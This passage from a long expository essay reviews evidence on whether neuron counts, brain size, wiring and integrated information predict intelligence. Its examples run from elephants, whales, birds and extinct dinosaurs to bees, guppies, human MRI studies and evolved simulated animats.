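Brains of similar weight turned out to hold very different numbers of neurons. A capybara's brain weighs about 76 g and has 1.6 billion neurons, while a rhesus macaque's weighs about 87 g and has 6.4 billion. In a 2009 review, *The human brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel explained that larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. Neurons stay much the same size in larger primate brains, so a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh around 35 kg.

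Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, according to *Bird brains*. Reptiles have far fewer neurons for their brain size than birds or mammals. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* compared 251 species of reptile, bird and mammal, and found only four major changes in the relation between brain size and neuron number in more than 300 million years. Within one species, brain size is a better guide to neuron number. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports that fish bred for larger brains also had more neurons.

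In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that the brain of one adult male African elephant had three times as many neurons as a human brain, but that 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cerebral cortex had twice the mass of a human's but only a third as many neurons.

| | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex | Share in the cortex |
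|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | 19% |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 2% |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 27% |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 55% |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | 61% |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 2–4 kg | unknown | 37.2 billion (disputed) | unknown |

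The macaque figures come from a 2007 study by Herculano-Houzel's group and the bird figures from Olkowicz and colleagues (2016). Birds have no layered cortex, so their column gives figures for the *pallium*, the corresponding part of the forebrain. The human brains in the count came from older men and were a little heavier than average.

A macaw therefore has more forebrain neurons than a macaque, whose brain is four times as heavy. Birds also divide their neurons differently. Mammals have roughly four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, whereas parrots have 1.6 in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*.

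*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports 29 to 46 billion neocortical neurons per pilot whale, based on slices from ten animals. The average is almost twice the human number obtained by a similar method. Critics doubt these counts because whales belong to the same branch of mammals as cattle and giraffes, whose highly folded cortex has few neurons for its size. If whales follow the same rule, a pilot whale should have only about 3 billion. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* makes this argument against the higher figure.

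Neuron totals can differ twelvefold partly because of how researchers calculate them. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* estimated most of its totals for ten species of whale and dolphin by multiplying the cortex's area by its thickness and by the density of neurons in small samples. An error in any of these three numbers causes a proportional error in the total.

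The dispute matters because Herculano-Houzel and colleagues think the number of neurons in the cortex explains why humans outperform elephants. They had earlier proposed that ability depends on the number in the cortex and cerebellum combined, but elephants have about 256 billion of these and humans about 85 billion. The researchers now attribute the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons to its trunk and its very low-pitched calls, which is plausible. Still, neuron count, like brain weight, put humans first only after an adjustment. If the high whale count is right, humans don't come first even on the adjusted measure.

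### Comparing size and number with ability

Ranking species by neuron count and looking at which come first is a weak test, and giving many species the same tasks is a better one. Deaner's 2007 comparison of primates came close to this by pooling earlier experiments on about two dozen groups. Absolute brain size predicted performance better than brain size corrected for body size. Measures of the neocortex did no better than measures of the whole brain, which counts somewhat against the view that the cortex is mainly responsible for intelligence.

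Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) ran the largest direct comparison, testing the self-control of 567 animals from 36 species with two tasks. In one, the animal repeatedly finds food in the same container, then watches the experimenter move the food to another and has to resist going back to the first. In the other, the animal has to get food from a transparent tube by going round to the open end instead of bumping into the front. Absolute brain size was again the better predictor of performance, while the size of a species' social groups made no clear difference.

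Crows and their relatives soon complicated this result. When Can Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) gave them the tube task, ravens succeeded in 100% of trials, jackdaws in 97% and New Caledonian crows in 92%, much like great apes. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 27 times as much as a raven's, but its cortex has only about six times as many neurons as the raven's pallium, which makes the ravens' success less puzzling. The task can't show whether a chimpanzee has more self-control than a raven, because both score close to the maximum.

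Daniel Sol and colleagues (2022) instead studied behaviour in the wild, using notes that birdwatchers and ornithologists publish when they see a bird eat a new food or get at food in a new way. Among 111 species, those with more neurons in the pallium tended to have more recorded innovations. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes that innovation also goes with absolute and relative brain size. Since all three measures rise together, the study supports the correlation claim for birds but does not identify neuron number as the cause.

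A sense of number lets researchers measure ability on a finer scale. Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, combined 49 studies in which 672 birds and mammals of 33 species had to choose between two quantities. They assumed that an animal's impression of a number n varies around the true value with a standard deviation of w × n. The number w, the *Weber fraction*, is smaller in species that judge quantities more precisely. For quantities a and b, the chance of a correct choice is

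Φ( |a − b| / (w · √(a² + b²)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. An animal with w = 0.2 tells 8 from 10 correctly 78% of the time. With w = 0.1 it succeeds 94% of the time.

Bryer and colleagues then looked for traits that predict w, accounting for similarities between related species. The best predictors were the density of neurons in the cortex and general performance on other tasks. This fits the idea that neurons matter more than brain size. But density can't rank ability across all species, because the grey matter of a mouse's cortex has nearly six times as many neurons per milligram as a human's.

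Their test of neuron *number* is weaker still. Only 12 species had actual counts. For the remaining primates, Bryer and colleagues calculated the number of cortical neurons from brain mass M in grams:

cortical neurons = 37.8 million × M^0.891

For an 87 g macaque brain, the formula gives 2.0 billion neurons, but the count was 1.7 billion. More seriously, the formula adds no information about a species beyond its brain mass. It is a straight line on the logarithmic scales the analysis used, so among species whose neuron numbers come from the formula, ability correlates with neuron number exactly as it does with brain mass.

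Some small-brained primates do better than either measure would predict. Claudia Fichtel and colleagues (2020) gave three lemur species tests that other researchers had used on baboons, macaques, chimpanzees and orangutans. The smallest, the grey mouse lemur, has a brain of about 2 g, about 1/200 the weight of a chimpanzee's. The three lemur species did not differ significantly from one another. As a group, they did worse than the monkeys and apes on physical problems, such as tracking hidden food, but matched them on social ones, such as using a person's gestures. The result doesn't refute the claimed correlation for primates, but it shows that a very large difference in brain size can come with no measurable difference in performance on a whole class of tasks.

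### How many neurons did *Tyrannosaurus* have?

If neuron number did predict ability reliably, it could reveal the abilities of extinct animals. Herculano-Houzel tried this for dinosaurs in 2023. Brains rarely fossilise, but a skull preserves the cavity around the brain. An estimate of the neurons in the forebrain then takes four numbers:

neurons = cavity volume × share filled by brain × share that is forebrain × neurons per unit of volume

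Researchers can directly measure only the cavity that held a dinosaur's brain, so they have to estimate how many neurons it contained. Herculano-Houzel assumed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was warm-blooded and that its neuron count could be estimated from those of birds. She estimated that its forebrain had about 3 billion neurons, similar to a baboon's, and suggested that it had primate-like mental abilities.

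Kai Caspar and colleagues rejected this in 2024. The brain fills most of the brain cavity in many birds but much less of it in crocodiles, and they thought *Tyrannosaurus* was closer to crocodiles. They therefore assumed a smaller brain, along with a lower density of neurons, and their estimates were much lower. Errors in brain size and density multiply. If the brain could have filled anywhere from a third of the cavity to all of it, and the density is also uncertain by a factor of three, the highest estimate will be nine times the lowest.

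In 2025 Jensen and colleagues criticised Caspar's group in turn, relying on the *endothermic brain hypothesis*. It holds that warm-blooded animals need so much food that they evolved better ways to search for it, including mentally simulating possible actions. Larger brains and denser neurons would have evolved along with a warm body. On this view, a cold-blooded reptile is a poor model for a dinosaur.

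Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, replied that fossils do not support this. Several extinct groups that were probably warm-blooded, including plesiosaurs and most dinosaurs, kept brain cavities of the old reptilian shape, and some living cold-blooded fish have densely packed neurons. They also noted that neuron number rises with body mass in birds and mammals, so a very large dinosaur could have had many neurons without exceptional abilities.

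The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think that nobody can reliably estimate neuron numbers in these dinosaurs, and that such estimates can't settle how intelligent the animals were. They still disagree about warm-bloodedness and about inferring primate-like behaviour from neuron numbers. That inference would be doubtful even with an exact count of the neurons in a *Tyrannosaurus* brain.

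### Is there one scale of ability?

All these comparisons assume that species have different amounts of the same thing. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) rejects that assumption. It compares the search for the best neural measure of intelligence to an argument over whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders better captures how it works. Either may predict acceleration, but neither explains why a boat and an aeroplane have different engines. Acceleration is also a real quantity that anyone can measure, which intelligence may not be.

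The objection applies to one of the tasks MacLean's group used. Human babies of a certain age fail the moved-object test because they keep reaching for the object's old place. The same baby may pass if someone stands it up or attaches weights to its arms. Neither change should matter if the test measured only knowledge and self-control. Similarly, when three species of monkey watched sleight-of-hand tricks, how far a species could move its thumb against its fingers affected how the tricks fooled it. A species' score can therefore depend on its body as well as its brain.

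Willemet raises the related problem that brains are organized differently in different groups of mammals, so an elephant's brain is not a scaled-up monkey brain. Comparisons within one group avoid much of this problem, which makes Deaner's and Sol's results easier to interpret than a ranking of all animals.

The 2025 critique goes too far if it means that comparisons across species are worthless. Bryer and colleagues found that species that did well on other tasks also judged quantities more precisely, which would be odd if the species' abilities had nothing in common. But they had data on the other tasks for only some of their species. It is hard to dispute a moderate version of the critique, that a correlation between neuron number and performance on a few tasks designed by humans doesn't give a general ranking of minds.

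### A million neurons or fewer

Insects provide a stricter test of whether intelligence needs many parts. In *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued that much of a large brain exists for reasons other than intelligence. Some of it does the routine work of running a large body, and neurons must be larger because signals have farther to travel. Larger brains also contain many copies of the same circuits. Extra copies make the senses more precise, let the brain process more things at once and add room for memories, but Chittka and Niven doubted that they produce new kinds of ability.

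A honeybee's brain has slightly under a million neurons, about 90,000 times fewer than a human's. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to enter a Y-shaped maze past a coloured sign and then choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees then matched striped patterns they had not seen in training. Bees that learned the task with smells could transfer it to colours. The bees had learned something like "choose the same", because remembering particular colours or smells would not have helped them with the new signs.

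Bumblebees can also improve on what they see other bees do. Olli Loukola and colleagues (2017) trained some bees to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. These bees then demonstrated the task to others, always moving the farthest of three balls because the experimenters had glued the other two down. When all three balls were loose, the bees that had watched usually moved the nearest one, even when it was a different colour from the demonstrator's ball.

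In one experiment that Bryer and colleagues cite, bees told 4 items from 8 54% of the time when they received only rewards, and 64% of the time when they were also punished for wrong choices. An animal with w = 0.2 would be right about 99% of the time. Bees do better when they can fly past the items one by one. Vera Vasas and Chittka (2019) showed that an artificial network of just four neurons can estimate numbers this way, because the movement turns a difficult visual comparison into a short sequence of simple signals. The network can't do anything else a bee does, but its success means that counting tests may be a poor guide to how many neurons an animal needs.

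An adult wasp of the genus *Megaphragma* is about a fifth of a millimetre long, smaller than some single-celled organisms, and has around 7,400 neurons. Alexey Polilov found in 2012 that more than 95% of these neurons lose their nuclei before adulthood, so the isotropic fractionator would miss nearly all of them. The wasp can still fly, feed and find the eggs of other insects in which to lay its own. These abilities might all be inborn, but somewhat larger wasps called *Trichogramma* can also learn. After one successful ride on a mated butterfly to her egg-laying site, a female wasp learns to respond to the scent that the male butterfly left on his mate.

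These insects are good evidence against a floor anywhere near the number of neurons in a mammal's brain. Like Darwin's ant, they don't refute the claim that there is a floor, because a tiny brain can still be complex, and a wasp that flies and learns one scent is far from having general intelligence. Bees come closer because they can learn a wider range of things, but they have over a hundred times as many neurons as the wasp.

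Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish developed large brains independently of vertebrates. An octopus has about half a billion neurons, most of them in its arms, which keep exploring for a while after being severed. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species of these animals to find out why some have larger brains. Species that live in shallow water or on the sea floor, where food is richer and the surroundings more varied, tended to have larger brains, but sociable species did not.

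Basava and colleagues did not test how well any of the animals learn or solve problems, and they don't claim that habitat caused the difference. Their predictions came from a mathematical model in which a bigger brain stores more useful knowledge but needs more food. For simplicity, the model represents a brain's size, complexity and organisation by a single number. It therefore can't show whether a brain must become more complex to become more capable, because the two are equivalent in the model.

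### Copying a circuit

Neuron number is only one of the three counts in structural complexity, and it can rise while a brain's plan stays almost the same. Suppose that evolution copies a circuit ten times. The number of neurons and the number of links both increase tenfold, but the number of cell types does not change. Nor does the description get much longer. For n copies of a circuit x,

K(n copies of x) ≤ K(x) + about log₂ n + small terms

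since it is enough to describe the circuit once and say how many copies to make.

The elephant's cerebellum may be a natural example of adding neurons without adding much complexity. Other mammals have on average 4.2 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. At that ratio, the elephant's cerebellum would have about 23 billion neurons, but it has 251 billion. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cite earlier work that found the usual mammalian layout there, and many of the extra cells must be granule cells, a small and very common type. If the extra neurons repeat an existing pattern, the plan for the cerebellum may be only a few dozen bits longer, since 40 bits can specify any number of repeats up to a trillion. Nobody has mapped the connections in enough detail to be sure.

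Insect brains seem to have fewer neurons of each type than human brains do. A full wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, contains about 139,000 neurons of more than 8,400 types, or around 16 neurons per type. Siletti and colleagues' finest division of the human brain has 3,313 clusters, or an average of more than 20 million neurons each. The fly researchers sorted cells largely by shape and connections, while Siletti and colleagues used gene activity, so the type counts are not comparable. But even if a finer sorting of human cells found a thousand times as many types, each would still have over 20,000 neurons on average.

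Copies can still make an animal more capable. If several circuits estimate the same quantity with independent errors, averaging n estimates divides the error by √n. Four copies of a number circuit would therefore halve the Weber fraction, and an animal that told 8 from 10 correctly 78% of the time would do so 94% of the time. Real neurons often share their errors, which makes the gain smaller. The ability would still improve with hardly any increase in description length, which contradicts the increment claim if complexity is measured that way.

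This holds for the plan by which the brain grows, but not for the finished brain. Once an animal starts to learn, each copy can store something different, so a full description of the adult brain has to list those differences. A bigger brain built from copies can therefore hold more information. But more room for memories doesn't necessarily improve reasoning, as with Kim Peek and the pigeons.

### Different connections

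Chittka and Niven thought that the way neurons connect may matter more than their number. In *Of mice and men*, Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined *dendrites*, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. The upper layers of the human cortex have about 26,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, compared with 138,000 in the mouse. Pyramidal cells, the main type, are larger in humans and branch much more densely near the cell body.

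Kanari and colleagues then built two model networks, one human and one mouse, from digital copies of real neurons. They allowed connections where the branches of two cells came within two thousandths of a millimetre of each other and picked among these at random until 4% of all possible links existed. They measured each network's complexity by looking for groups of neurons in which every pair is linked and the links all run in a consistent order, from a first neuron to a last. The largest such groups of pyramidal cells had 13 members in the human model and 10 in the mouse model. The human model also had about three times as many groups, even though it had fewer pyramidal cells and fewer incoming connections per cell. Simply enlarging the mouse neurons did not reproduce the human pattern.

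The result shows how changing the shape of one part can alter a whole network without adding parts. But it comes from a computer reconstruction, and real brains don't form connections at random. Comparing two species also can't establish that the branching makes humans more intelligent, since humans and mice differ in many other ways.

At a larger scale, researchers have mapped which areas of the cortex send fibres to which others. Magrou, Joyce and colleagues (2024), in *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque*, compare maps made with the same method. They divide the number of direct links between areas by the number that could exist:

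density = E / (N · (N − 1))

Connection density, the share of possible links between brain areas that exist, is 0.97 in the mouse, 0.62 in the marmoset (a small monkey) and 0.62 to 0.66 in the macaque. The area that first receives signals from the eyes connects with all the others in the mouse, but almost only with other visual areas in monkeys.

The mouse's cortex is more complex for its number of areas if complexity is measured by counting links, but less complex if it is measured by description length. A network with nearly all its possible links can be described by listing the few that are missing, whereas one with 62% of them needs a longer list. If links occurred independently at random, recording which ones exist would take about 0.19 bits per possible link at a density of 0.97 and about 0.96 bits, five times as much, at 0.62. The true difference could be smaller, because links become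 rarer with distance in all these species, and a rule based on distance reproduces many features of the network, though it can't predict whether any particular link exists.

Magrou and colleagues argue that keeping areas separate lets a monkey hold precise information in mind and recombine it as its goals require, while the mouse's dense network suits quick reactions to danger. This is their interpretation of the anatomy, and they didn't test either ability. Brain size may explain much of the difference in network density, as Changizi suggested it does for the number of specialised areas. The marmoset and macaque have nearly the same density, although a macaque's brain is about ten times as heavy, so density alone doesn't distinguish the two monkeys.

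Brain areas can also grow at different rates. In *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026) compared parts of the brain in 182 mammal species. When a core set of older brain structures is ten times larger, the neocortex is typically about 25 times larger, but the regions for smell are only about 4.6 times larger. Species with a larger neocortex than expected tend to have smaller smell regions than expected, with a correlation of −0.63. In the nine-banded armadillo, which finds its food by smell, the neocortex is 2.8 times smaller than expected. Its smell regions are 1.5 times larger than expected, and its hippocampus, a region important for memory, is two times larger.

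To explain why memory and smell regions grow together, Imam and colleagues examined artificial neural networks trained on different tasks. They arranged what each network had learned on a flat sheet so that similar items lay close together. Networks for sight, touch and hearing produced orderly maps, in which neighbouring points drew on neighbouring parts of the eye, skin or pitch range. Networks for smell and for remembering relations between things produced broken maps that drew on scattered inputs. The team concluded that the two kinds of problem need different wiring. When they let simulated networks with both kinds of wiring evolve for different tasks, one kind expanded at the other's expense, as in the animals.

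Willemet had earlier questioned whether the trade-off between the neocortex and the older regions is real. In the comparison where monkeys and apes had about twice as much neocortex as carnivores, their memory and smell regions were no smaller overall than those of carnivores. Imam and colleagues studied far more species but measured relative size differently, and a region can be small relative to one part of the brain but normal relative to another. Their simulation shows that competition for space could produce the pattern, but doesn't establish that it did. They also didn't compare the animals' abilities, so a large neocortex in their data may mean only that a species relies more on sight than smell.

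## Tests within one species and in simulated brains, 2010 to 2026

Comparisons between species rarely show what makes one animal more capable than another, because species differ in many ways at once. A raven and a chimpanzee differ in ancestry, body size, senses and limbs as well as in neuron number, and a task that suits one may not suit the other. Individuals of the same species share most of these features. Caspar and colleagues point out that if more neurons always meant better performance, individuals with more neurons should also outperform others of their own species.

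In a breeding experiment, researchers select animals for one trait over several generations and observe which other traits change with it. In a computer simulation, they can rerun evolution dozens of times and inspect every part of the resulting brains. But individuals of one species differ from each other less than species do, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and a simulated brain is far simpler than any animal's.

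### Brain volume and test scores in people

Broca and Galton had no intelligence test and no way to measure a living person's brain. Researchers had both by the late 1980s, when magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) became available. The first study to compare MRI brain volumes with intelligence, in 1991, covered only 40 college students and found a correlation of 0.51. Later estimates were much lower. Most of them came from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

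| | People | Correlation (r) | Variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MRI study, 1991 | 40 | 0.51 | 26% |
| First meta-analysis, 2003 | 858 | 0.37 | 14% |
| Meta-analysis by Pietschnig's group, 2015 | 6,778 | 0.24 | 6% |
| UK Biobank study, 2019 | 13,608 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Meta-analysis by Pietschnig's group, 2022 | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 6% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. For r = 0.24 it is 0.0576, so differences in brain volume account for about 6% of the variation in test scores. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 3.6 points above average. But the scores of people with identical brain volumes vary almost as much as those of people in general, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. If we pick two people at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher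 score about 58% of the time, assuming both quantities follow a normal distribution.

Early estimates of the correlation between brain volume and IQ were too high partly because of selective publication. In the data behind the 2015 meta-analysis, the correlation was 0.30 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculation with many different rules for choosing and combining studies. Most reasonable versions gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37.

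Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, registered their analysis plan in advance to avoid selective publication. They used data from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers, and controlled for age, sex, height, socioeconomic circumstances and genetic ancestry. Height and sex matter because tall people and men tend to have larger brains. Brain size had a correlation of 0.19 with scores on a test of fluid ability and 0.12 with years of education. One of the researchers told Penn Today that other influences account for 98% of the variation in performance, an even larger share than the table implies.

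The correlation of 0.19 is probably too low, because the test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit. People who took it twice got scores that correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. An unreliable test weakens any correlation, roughly according to

measured r = true r × √reliability

With a test reliability of 0.65, a measured correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.24, which matches the meta-analyses. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports that studies with longer and more varied tests have tended to find higher correlations, up to 0.39.

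So the correlation is real but modest, and it supports the correlation claim only if brain volume is a fair measure of complexity. Nave and colleagues' brain volumes included the fluid in and around the brain, though grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, was mainly responsible for the correlation. The study also can't show that larger brains raise scores, because something else, such as a healthy childhood, could increase both.

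Among individuals of one species, a larger brain may not contain more neurons. Teles, Melo and colleagues raised tilapia in four tanks that held 15, 30, 60 or 120 fish (*Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, 2025). Tilapia grow larger when they have fewer companions, and the 80 adults studied weighed 0.1 to 33.5 grams. Across the tanks, larger fish had larger brains with more neurons. Within a tank, however, fish with more neurons had them packed more densely in brains that were no larger. The team cites similar findings in mice and chickens. If the same is true of people, brain scans that measure only volume are a poor guide to who has more neurons.

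Volume also doesn't measure how neurons connect. In 2018 Erhan Genç and colleagues estimated the density and branching of the cortex's wiring with a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water through tissue. People who scored higher on a reasoning test tended to have sparser, less branched wiring. This pattern is the opposite of the one between humans and mice, since human neurons branch more densely than mouse neurons.

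If complexity means the number of connections, Genç's result is evidence against the claim that intelligence and complexity are correlated among people. But water movement is only an indirect sign of branching, and no scan can count the connections in a living brain. Caspar and colleagues cite other work from Genç's group, which estimated neuron number from anatomical measures, as evidence that having more neurons moderately helps intelligence, with marked differences between men and women.

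### Guppies bred for larger brains

Researchers can experimentally change brain size in animals. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for five generations, selecting three lines for large brains relative to body size and three for small ones. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports that females from the large-brained lines had brains about 15.4% heavier than those from the small-brained lines, with 11.9% more neurons. An average guppy brain has 4.3 million neurons, so the difference is about half a million.

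Fish from the large-brained lines did better in tests of number, maze and reversal learning, the last of which requires the fish to abandon a rule that no longer works. They also differed in how well they judged mates and avoided predators. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision doesn't explain the results. Larger brains involved a trade-off, since these fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

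This is stronger evidence than a correlation between species, because the experimenters chose which fish bred and the lines had a recent common ancestry. But it doesn't prove that the extra neurons caused the better learning, since selection for brain size could also have changed something else in the brain. The lines did not differ in the relative sizes of 11 major brain regions, and their neurons were about equally dense. So the large-brained guppies had more neurons but apparently the same arrangement, and adding neurons without changing the arrangement takes hardly any extra description.

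### Better learning without a larger brain

In Swiss mice, by contrast, Neves and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of neurons in the hippocampus and performance in behavioural tests. Ordinary mice of one strain may vary too little in neuron number for a small effect to show up, whereas breeding had widened the differences among the guppies.

Another group of mice became better learners without being selected for brain size or learning. In *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025) compared mice bred for a high resting metabolic rate with mice bred for a low one. The two lines' rates now differ by about 50%. The high-metabolism mice were better at learning to find rewards and to recognise signals of something unpleasant. Yet neither their brains nor their hippocampi were larger than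 those of the low-metabolism mice.

High-metabolism mice had more densely packed neurons in the hippocampus than mice from randomly bred lines. They also had more *dendritic spines*, the small bumps where a neuron receives signals, in the part of the hippocampus where most signals arrive. Chemical staining suggested that their neurons used more energy. So a brain can improve without growing, but these mice don't show that learning can improve without added complexity. If more spines mean more connections, one of the three counts in structural complexity went up.

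Neuron number alone doesn't explain the result, because the high- and low-metabolism mice did not differ significantly in neuron density. The evidence is also thin, since the study had only one high-metabolism line, one low-metabolism line and four randomly bred lines, and the spine counts came from five mice per line. Goncerzewicz and colleagues note that treating every mouse as independent would have made the difference in neuron density look overwhelming. But mice in the same line are related, and the correct calculation, which accounts for this, puts the result right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

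Newsinfo's *Маленький мозг — острый ум*, a Russian news report on a paper in *Biology Letters*, says researchers measured 1,682 skulls of adult dogs from 172 breeds in the natural history museum in Bern. They compared the space for the brain, relative to body mass, with ratings of each breed's behaviour. Breeds with relatively smaller brains tended to respond better to training and to have better short-term memory, which appears to reverse the usual expectation.

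The measure, which Newsinfo describes as the ratio of brain size to body mass, may explain part of this, since that ratio tends to fall as bodies get larger. The Newsinfo report also says that breeders developed large breeds for jobs such as guarding and searching, so these dogs could combine a low ratio with good training scores for reasons unrelated to their brains. Trainability also depends on a willingness to cooperate with people, which breeders have selected for directly. Domestic dogs have brains about 20% smaller than those of wolves, but they are good at reading human gestures and tones of voice, so any test of whether a smaller brain has made dogs less able needs to specify the ability.

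### What integrated information measures

The animal studies measured size, neuron number and a few features of cells. In simulated brains, researchers can measure how strongly the parts of a whole network depend on one another. One such measure is the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information*, which is roughly the information that a network carries as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately. Tononi also regards it as a measure of consciousness, but researchers use it in the simulations as a measure of complexity.

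In a system of two switches, A and B, each switch is on or off with equal probability and copies the other at every step. Someone who sees both switches can work out both of their previous states, which is two bits. Seeing only A reveals nothing about A's own previous state, because A has just copied B, and the same is true of B. The integrated information is two bits because the pair carries two bits about its past, while neither switch alone carries any about its own.

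If each switch instead keeps its own state, the two together still carry two bits about the past, but each carries one bit by itself, so the integrated information is zero. The two networks have the same number of parts and links and the same storage capacity. Integrated information therefore measures something that the counts of structural complexity and information content do not.

To calculate it for a larger network, we cut the network into parts and find how much more uncertain the past becomes when we look at each part in isolation:

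loss = Σ H(part before | part after) − H(whole before | whole after)

Here H(X | Y) is the entropy left in X when Y is known. The loss is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits for the switches that copy each other and 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 bits for those that keep their own state. Integrated information is the loss at the network's weakest cut, corrected for parts of unequal size.

Finding the weakest cut means trying every way of dividing the network. There are about 4.2 million ways to divide 12 units into groups, and no computer could try them all for the 302 neurons of a roundworm. A single unconnected unit also makes the network's integrated information zero, because cutting it off loses nothing. Researchers therefore look for the group of units within the network that has the most integrated information and report its value.

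### Brains that evolved to cross a maze

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, applied a measure of integrated information to simulated animals whose brains had 12 on-off units. Six were sensors, two controlled movement and four were internal units that could serve as memory. Each animal had to cross a maze of parallel walls, with one door in each wall. A signal in the doorway indicated whether the next door lay to the right, but it vanished as soon as the animal moved on, so the animal had to remember it to cross the maze efficiently.

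Evolution began with 300 random genomes, which determined how the units were linked and how they responded. The animals that crossed the maze most efficiently left the most descendants, with random mutations, for 50,000 generations. The whole experiment ran 64 times. The best animal reached 88% of perfect performance, close to the 93% of a controller that the researchers designed by hand. (Neither could reach 100% because the simulation forced every brain to behave slightly at random.)

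Across the 64 runs, final performance and integrated information had a rank correlation of 0.937. Five other measures based on information had correlations from 0.34 to 0.78. These results can't independently show that complexity rises with ability, because Edlund and colleagues used performance to judge the measures. They assumed that a good measure of a brain's complexity should rise as the animal adapts, and they looked for the measure that did so best.

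Their best animal was also simpler than its 12 units suggest. When the researchers disabled its four internal units one at a time, only one affected its performance. It crossed the maze using one bit of internal memory and a record of which way it was already moving.

Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, reran the experiment 126 times for 60,000 generations each. The correlation between performance and complexity was weaker this time, at 0.79 when calculated as in the earlier study. Within single runs it averaged 0.69 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so something other than performance was also affecting how complex the brains became.

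In a plot of complexity against performance, no brain at a given level of performance fell below a certain amount of integrated information, and that minimum rose as performance improved. Above the minimum, the brains varied widely, limited only by the most integrated information that 12 units can hold. Three other measures showed a similar pattern, including one of how much information the sensors provide about the next movement. The near-optimal brain that the researchers had designed by hand was just above the minimum, with 1.68 bits of integrated information.

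The lower edge of the plot is an experimental counterpart of m(L), the least complexity of any system with intelligence of at least L. This edge rises with performance, which supports the increment claim for this task and this kind of brain. The scatter above it counts against the sufficiency claim, since many brains had much more integrated information than others that performed equally well. The correlation varied so much because brains that stay near the minimum become more complex as they improve, while brains far above it can gain or lose complexity without performing any differently.

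Joshi and colleagues note that extra complexity did not put these simulated animals at a disadvantage. Real brains use energy, and the small guts of the large-brained guppies suggest that evolution would remove at least some of the excess.

The researchers also checked whether complexity would persist without selection. After 45,000 generations, when the best animals had reached 91% of perfect performance, they let the animals reproduce at random. Within 1,000 generations, the best performance had fallen to 0.03% and integrated information had almost disappeared. Selection for crossing mazes had therefore maintained the complexity, though the program did not reward complexity directly.

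Part of the minimum follows from the task, because an animal can't find doors unless some information passes from its sensors to its movements. The rest is less certain. Legg's lower bound covers every possible predictor, whereas this one comes only from the brains that evolved in 126 runs. An empty region on the plot suggests that simpler brains of equal ability are rare or hard to evolve, but doesn't prove that they can't exist.

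By other measures, complexity did not rise. Every brain had 12 units throughout, so the number of parts and the storage capacity stayed the same while performance rose from almost nothing to nearly 90%. Performance in a maze is also a narrow ability. The researchers changed the maze every 100 generations, which prevented the animals from adapting to one layout, but the only thing an animal learned during its life was where the next door was.

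### Harder tasks and missing sensors

If a task sets the minimum complexity a brain needs, a harder task should raise that minimum. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a game like Tetris, in which blocks drifted sideways as they fell. A simulated animal had to catch blocks of some widths and avoid others. Its brain had two sensors, up to four internal units and two units for movement. Each sensor could detect only whether a block was directly overhead, and the gap between the two sensors was a blind spot.

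The team ran evolution 50 times for each of four versions of the game. They used a newer definition of integrated information, so their figures aren't comparable with those from the maze, but zero still means the network has no integration.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widths to catch | 1 | 1 | 1 and 4 | 3 and 6 |
| Widths to avoid | 3 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
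| Average final score | 94% | 94% | 83% | 80% |
| Best score without integration | 100% | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Best score with integration | 100% | 100% | 100%, briefly | 98% |

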